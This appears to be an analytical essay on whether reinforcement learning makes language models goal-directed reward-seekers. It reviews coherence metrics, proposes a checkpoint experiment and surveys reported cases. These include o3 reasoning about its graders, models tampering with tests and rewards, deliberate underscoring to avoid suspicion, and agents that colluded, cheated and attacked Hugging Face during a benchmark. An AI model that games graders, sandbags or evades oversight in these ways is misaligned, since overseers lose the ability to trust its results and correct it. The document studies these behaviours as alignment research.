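| Stay in A, leave B for A | 35.4% of reward functions | 1.42 |
| Stay in B, leave A for B | 35.4% | 1.42 |
| Always walk to the other room | 29.2% | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it is in | almost none | about 0 |

If staying in room A gives more reward than staying in room B, the robot should leave B for A, and vice versa. A robot that stays in whichever room it starts in acts as if it preferred A while in A and B while in B. The measure gives it a score near zero, although staying in either room is sensible by itself.

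Larger environments have too many policies to list, so Xu trained a classifier to estimate whether a policy was optimized for a random reward or chosen at random. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the random-reward method, the policy's coherence is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Xu and Rivera (2024) describe the tests in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions per state, solved half of them for a sparse reward (one that covers only some of the possible moves), and gave the other half random policies. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state forever. Policies optimal for a reward did this less often and kept more options open, which fits the power-seeking theorem of Turner, Smith and colleagues.

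Xu and Rivera then tested the idea on LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies on mathematics problems, training some on one randomly chosen token per answer, some on ten, and some on all of them. A classifier that read the copies' internal activations correctly ranked them by how many tokens they had trained on, even when they had trained on different problems from those used to build the classifier. Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary. The classifier detected how sparsely the training signal covered the answers, but this does not show that a model trained on one token per answer has a goal.

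The original proposal also allows for under-optimized policies, because requiring exact optimality would give almost every real agent zero coherence. Xu suggested sampling policies that earn some percentage of the maximum reward, for example by stopping their training early. A policy that falls short of the maximum on many reward functions can then still score well on coherence, and researchers could measure its coherence separately from how much reward it earns.

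### Actions that a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict it. The paper measures how well the hypothesis that an agent is pursuing a utility function predicts the agent's actions, compared with assuming that it acts at random. So that imperfect agents can also count as goal-directed, the measure compares the agent with a family of policies ranging from completely random to optimal, each as random as possible for the average utility it earns.

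In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse starts between two squares, and one of them, chosen at random, contains cheese. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting member of the family also does so 80 percent of the time. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. They also prove that rescaling the utility function leaves the score unchanged, and that an agent scores 0 for any goal it can't influence.

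With only two options, this score depends entirely on the success rate. A mouse that succeeds 60 percent of the time scores 0.02, and one that succeeds 99 percent of the time scores 0.64. If the utility function is the training reward, plotting the score over a run would add nothing to the reward curve. It would also be misleading early on, because an agent that reliably avoids the cheese gets the same basic score as one that reliably reaches it. A two-action policy whose success rate rose from 1 to 99 percent would start at 0.64, fall to 0 at 50 percent, and return to 0.64. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score can be made negative for agents that do worse than chance, which would fix this.

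When an agent's goal is unknown, as it often is, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. The class has to be limited, because otherwise even a lookup table would get the maximum score, from a utility function that rewards exactly its entries. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical problems with this definition and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. That conclusion may be too strong for the present purpose, because researchers who fix the class of goals in advance and apply it to every checkpoint of a model can still learn whether the score rises or falls during training, even if another class would give different numbers.

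### Agents that trained for longer

*Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a follow-up by Xu, comes closest to plotting these measures over the course of training. It uses Taxi, a standard small environment in which an agent earns 20 points for delivering a passenger to the right place and loses points for illegal moves and wasted time. Xu trained 50 agents on rewards that appeared only at the end of an episode and 50 on random rewards for every move, each for 1,000 episodes. He then trained classifiers to distinguish the two groups. Since the real Taxi reward is fairly sparse, agents that had learned it well should resemble the first group.

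As a sanity check, Xu changed 70 to 80 actions of a well-trained agent so that it got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated it less coherent, as he had expected. He then compared agents that had trained on the real reward for different lengths of time. The ratings followed the pattern he expected up to about 10,000 episodes, but then declined.

Xu attributes the decline to the classifier rather than to long training making agents less coherent. The classifier's examples were all agents trained for 1,000 episodes, so in his view it couldn't reliably classify agents trained for much longer. He adds that a reliable measurement might then take about as much computing as the training itself. If he's right, the rise below 10,000 episodes is also hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect how much the agents resembled the classifier's examples. The agents were tables of values trained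 by Q-learning, a relative of value iteration, so the result may not carry over to policy gradients or neural networks.

Xu guessed that reinforcement learning from human feedback would make language models more coherent than pretraining and supervised fine-tuning alone would, but he expected the KL penalty and the non-sparse rewards to keep them from optimizing fully. He didn't test either guess.

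Højmark and colleagues compared checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a single run, but they measured only how closely the model followed its grader. No study published by October 2026 appears to measure general coherence across reinforcement learning checkpoints of one language model, although a limited search could easily have missed one.

### How to run a checkpoint study

The experiment would train one open language model with one reinforcement learning recipe. The researchers would save a copy of the model before training and after 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, and so on, until the reward stopped rising. For each copy, they would record a coherence score from a fixed set of choices and the average reward on the training tasks, which gives the copy's distance from the fitted reward ceiling.

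Every copy has to be able to carry out both options in each choice, because otherwise an improvement in skill would look like a change in preference. Asking for a program in one of two simple coding styles would work. The researchers would also have to vary which style the grader prefers and which one the user prefers, as Højmark and colleagues did, so that a model that always uses recursion out of habit would match the grader's preference only half the time.

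Measuring coherence would also require sampling each choice repeatedly and comparing the results across contexts. Suppose two models each side with the grader in 70 percent of attempts. The first does so 70 percent of the time in every context, while the second always does so in 70 percent of contexts and never in the others. The first behaves like an agent with one weak preference, and the second like a bundle of context-specific rules. If siding with the grader is the target, Hägele and colleagues' formula for tests gives the first model an error-incoherence of 70 percent and the second 0, which is the wrong way round for this purpose because the first behaves more like a single agent. MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't distinguish the models, since it is 0.08 for both.

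Ten attempts per context would usually be enough to distinguish the two models, because the first would make the same choice all ten times in fewer than 3 percent of contexts and the second would do so in every context. In the main test, the researchers would then infer a ranking from a model's choices in half of the contexts and use it to predict the model's choices in the other half, including kinds of task that never appeared in training. The score should measure how much more accurate these predictions are than those of an observer who knows only the model's habits for each kind of task.

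If under-optimization preserves incoherence, the coherence score should stay low while reward is far below its ceiling and rise as reward approaches it. An early rise would count against this claim, as would a score that stayed flat after reward had levelled off.

A second run should use the same number of attempts spread over many more kinds of task and grader, to separate the effect of training length from that of variety. Further runs could add a KL penalty or stronger weight decay. The researchers should repeat each run with different random seeds, because a jump in one run might be due to what the model happened to try first.

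The results could still mislead in two ways. A model that recognizes the test might choose what it expects the researchers to want, and a late copy would probably be better at this than an early one. Teaching each copy about its grader also requires extra fine-tuning, which could change the early copies more than the late ones. Adding a few contexts where the model has no reason to suspect a test would help with the first problem, and giving the same facts in the prompt instead would help check for the second.

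The experiment would need a moderate amount of compute by industry standards. With Khatri and colleagues' standard recipe, a run that came close to its ceiling would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, and each additional condition would take about as many again. A smaller version could use Taxi, with new comparison agents trained for as long as each agent under test. That would show whether the decline Xu reported after 10,000 episodes was real. It couldn't show whether pretraining had already given a model coherent preferences, because a Taxi agent starts with none.

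## Observations of frontier models after heavy reinforcement learning

Until somebody runs such a study, the evidence about training on the largest scale comes from AI companies' commercial models. The strongest of these have had far more reinforcement learning than any language model had in 2022, when Turner wrote his essay. Outside researchers have tested several of them, and developers have published parts of the models' reasoning. Nearly all of this evidence is about what a model did or wrote, which could often have resulted from a habit, a wish for reward or some other aim.

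### The baseline from 2024

The usual point of comparison is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an Anthropic experiment by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues that Turner cites in support of his view. The model tampered with its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

At that rate, 100,000 attempts at similar tasks would include about 24 cases of tampering, which high reward could then reinforce. The motive in the 8 cases is also unclear. A model that has learned to repair code might edit a reward function simply because it is faulty.

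### What o3 wrote about its graders

OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented case since then. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied it for OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that the released model sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", and that its beliefs about being tested affected how often it misbehaved.

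In March 2026, OpenAI traced the remarks to a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of answers to alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Broader reasoning about how somebody might grade, reward or monitor the model became more common on both types of test. OpenAI calls this metagaming, after players who choose their moves using knowledge from outside the game.

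In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This suggests that the rise wasn't just a result of the model writing more and so mentioning everything more often.

Another test suggests that the remarks were more than a verbal tic. When the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, remarks about being evaluated became much more common over training. There was no such increase when they said that a score below the threshold would block deployment. The model's reasoning therefore depended on the incentives in the task. This doesn't establish that the model had a general goal, because a habit triggered by conflicts of interest could also explain the result.

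OpenAI also saw very little successful reward hacking in the training environments over this period, so the model probably didn't learn to think about graders as a by-product of cheating. Thinking about graders may have increased reward even when the model solved tasks honestly, because guessing what the hidden tests check helps a model write a program that passes them. According to the equations in *Physics of RL*, varied training favours general strategies of this kind.

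In some transcripts, the model appears to state its motive outright. In one, it must give a safety board a copy of answers it has already submitted in private, and honest answers might cost it an upgrade. It writes that it has to decide what to say "to maximize final reward" and that it cares only about its grade for this conversation. But it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. In this test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated and ended close to where it had started, while reasoning about reward and oversight increased. If that reasoning had been driving the model's choices, they probably should have changed too. OpenAI concedes that the chain of thought doesn't directly show why the model took the misaligned actions.

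The online discussion of OpenAI's post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* gives some support to the view that the model acts from habit. One of the researchers described cases in which the model went to great lengths to find an interpretation on which its developers wanted the misaligned action. A model would write this sort of thing if its earlier training had inclined it towards an action and it then looked for a justification. In one family of tests, only about one variant in 100, a request for a realistic phishing email, drew extensive reasoning about grading. The researchers also saw almost no such reasoning on very simple coding tasks, but a lot of it when they asked the model to fix bugs in a codebase. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show what OpenAI takes them to show.

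### Evidence that doesn't rely on stated reasons

When Højmark and colleagues put a choice between grader and users in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote code in the style that users wanted. In another transcript, a model sided with users explicitly because it thought graders would reward that. Because a reward-seeker can pass such a test by seeking reward, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through invented documents.

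The main experiment compared the influence of four authorities on o3: the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. It used four saved versions of the model, with 36 fine-tuned copies of each to cover every pair of authorities, three features of coding style and both ways of assigning the preferences. The results were averaged over 14 coding tests. The grader's influence grew over training against each of the other three authorities, while the balance within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, and not to authorities in general.

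The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on the test in which the model breaks a promise, but weaker and less certain on longer programming tasks and on coding tasks that contain an ethical dilemma. This uneven pattern fits a model that learned to consider what the grader wants in some settings better than one with a single settled goal of pleasing the grader, which should show the change everywhere. Højmark and colleagues mention a more mundane possibility: the fine-tuned models may have recalled the invented documents less often in some tests.

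In a second test, where completing the task meant falsifying reports, the late version's dishonesty also depended on its beliefs about the grader. So the promise-breaking result isn't specific to one scenario, though both tests force a choice between honesty and finishing a task.

Early and late versions of o3 barely differed on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. They reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so in at least 7 percent the model must have acted for the grader without mentioning it. These percentages did not reflect the change that the invented documents revealed.

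Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks and that had learned to cheat by changing the test files. In the short Python tasks, they measured how much more often a model used a style when its documents said the grader preferred it than when they said the grader preferred the opposite. With the training, this difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating trick, so the models had learned something broader than the trick. This weakens the separation between specification gaming and reward optimization, because learning to game the tests made the models more responsive to whatever scores them. It doesn't show that they would give up a task for reward, as Turner's definition of reward optimization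 requires.

Højmark and colleagues summarize evidence from inside models, reported in several of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones, and the distinction grew stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

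The Fable 5 result is probably the most direct evidence that thinking about graders helps a frontier model earn reward. However, it is compatible with an ordinary motive. A programmer might do worse without knowing which features a client will check, yet still care mainly about the client.

### What later training did to o3

The o3 that OpenAI released had also gone through safety training. OpenAI ran several alignment tests on it and on the late version from the capabilities run, and the results were quite different.

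| Test | Metagaming, late version → released model | Misaligned actions, late version → released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Scoring low on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

After safety training, the misbehaviour almost vanished in one of the three tests and grew in another. If the training had removed a general goal, the misbehaviour would have disappeared from all three. The simplest explanation is that the model had learned separate responses to different situations. OpenAI suggests instead that the model keeps reasoning about what each environment rewards, and that safety training only corrects its guesses. If so, a single strategy would also give different results from test to test, depending on which guesses the training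 had corrected.

The drop in log falsification is also ambiguous, because the model may have become honest for good reasons or may have stopped writing down its thoughts about graders. OpenAI says it is still working to distinguish these explanations.

In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 also scores lower than the two versions from the capabilities run. According to the discussion there, OpenAI saw reasoning about the reward process increase again when it gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, though it hadn't studied this in depth. Such reversals are hard to explain if a model moves steadily towards one goal as total training grows. The order and kind of training seem to matter at least as much as the amount.

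Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI flagged and confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The high percentages in the table come from scenarios that researchers built to create a conflict.

### A test score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated on its ReAct setup, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

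METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The gap of more than twentyfold shows how much a score can differ from the skill it is supposed to measure. The same policy could look close to a reward optimum by one count and well short of it by the other. The gap is evidence about the test, not about how close the model came to its training optimum, because METR's tasks weren't the model's training tasks and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its training rewarded.

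A high rate of cheating doesn't show that a model pursues a high score. A model that had learned narrow tricks during training would cheat wherever they applied, and a more capable model may cheat more because it notices more flaws. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence the rate. Running the tasks while varying the model's beliefs about what the scorer accepts, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would help distinguish a fixed trick from a pursuit of whatever earns a high score.

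According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI's system card acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and made up research results. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current AIs routinely hardcode test cases, train on test data and play down problems. It describes this misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like that of a model that aims to do well in training and evaluation. This description is an informed impression, not a measurement. The behaviours the report lists all make work look better than it is, but they may or may not come from a common aim.

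### The agents of July 2026

A few weeks later, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through a known weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and spent days looking for ways to cheat. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

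Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and less an attempt to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible as set, and most of those that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake.

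Three different aims could explain this behaviour. The first is persistence. OpenAI calls the main model involved a "highly-persistent internal model". An agent that has learned to keep trying until a task is finished will run out of honest options when the task is impossible, and may then turn to dishonest ones even if it doesn't care about scores for their own sake.

However, the evidence for reward-seeking is stronger than it appears in that account. After reading a paper about the benchmark, the agents believed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, so agents that already had a correct answer could have submitted it and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to satisfy the scorer they imagined. A fixed habit of submitting whatever answer is available would have ended their work much sooner, so their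 beliefs about the scorer evidently shaped what they did.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This is hard to reconcile with a pure reward-seeker, which Redwood Research expects to care only about its own reward and to report a copy of itself if doing so increases that reward. The sacrifices were limited, though, because recruiters often picked agents with little budget left. They told at least one that it had nothing to lose because the scorer would disqualify it anyway. But the investigators found a general inclination to help "peers", and agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. A wish to help one's group is a third aim, which neither persistence nor reward explains well.

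Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified, all of them small tests that were easy to notice. When agents gave a reason for the tampering, it was to fool the scorer.

Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined it. This doesn't establish that the agents were all similarly inclined to attack, because their choices weren't independent. They read one another's messages and followed one another's instructions, so if a few influential agents had proposed something else, the rest might have followed them too. *Brief independent investigation* also quotes an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

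In this one benchmark, the agents kept the same objective for days, divided up the work and dropped approaches that had failed. A loose collection of habits would be unlikely to produce behavior this coherent. The incident doesn't show whether this model would pursue scores as single-mindedly when writing an essay or answering a user.

The episode also comes closer than any earlier observation to meeting one condition of Turner's prediction, that a system tries to deceive the process that assigns its reward. But the scorer was part of an evaluation, and its verdicts may never have been used as a training reward. The task was also impossible, so the agent couldn't choose between doing it and getting the reward, and the incident can't show which it would prefer.

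The investigation covered only a few days in July and did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorized message boards during training in May. The researchers had to rely on AI agents that they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading. Most of the leading agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down, so nobody knows how they would have finished.

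### Comparing one model with the next

The public record is mixed on whether each new generation of models is more interested in its graders, as would be expected if heavier reinforcement learning steadily increased that interest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 mentioned being evaluated more often than its recent predecessors, although *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on its system card, notes that another test pointed the other way.

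These remarks may not match what the models represent internally. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that the system card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that many of the evaluators come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

Even a clear trend from one model to the next would be hard to attribute to a single cause. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or between two versions of Claude, a developer can change the amount of reinforcement learning, the variety of tasks, the graders, the pretraining data and the safety training at once. Comparing checkpoints within o3's training run avoids most of this problem because they share a starting point and a recipe. That comparison covers only one run, but OpenAI also reports that metagaming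 increased over the course of other recent runs, which makes a fluke less likely.

The published comparisons also order o3's checkpoints by stage of training, not by distance from the reward optimum. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the late version was close to its fitted ceiling or still improving quickly. The rise in sensitivity to the grader is therefore evidence about the effects of more training, and only indirectly about the effects of getting closer to the optimum.

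Selection bias affects almost all the other evidence. Højmark and colleagues label their transcripts as cherry-picked, and harmless evaluation runs don't prompt investigations. A single incident can also have several explanations. In one case from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately gave up some of its score by submitting a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reward-seeker might do that if it expected a penalty for cheating, but so might a model protecting some longer-term aim or one imitating stories about cheats.

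More recent documents include some reassuring findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives a reason to check such findings. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly that model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.
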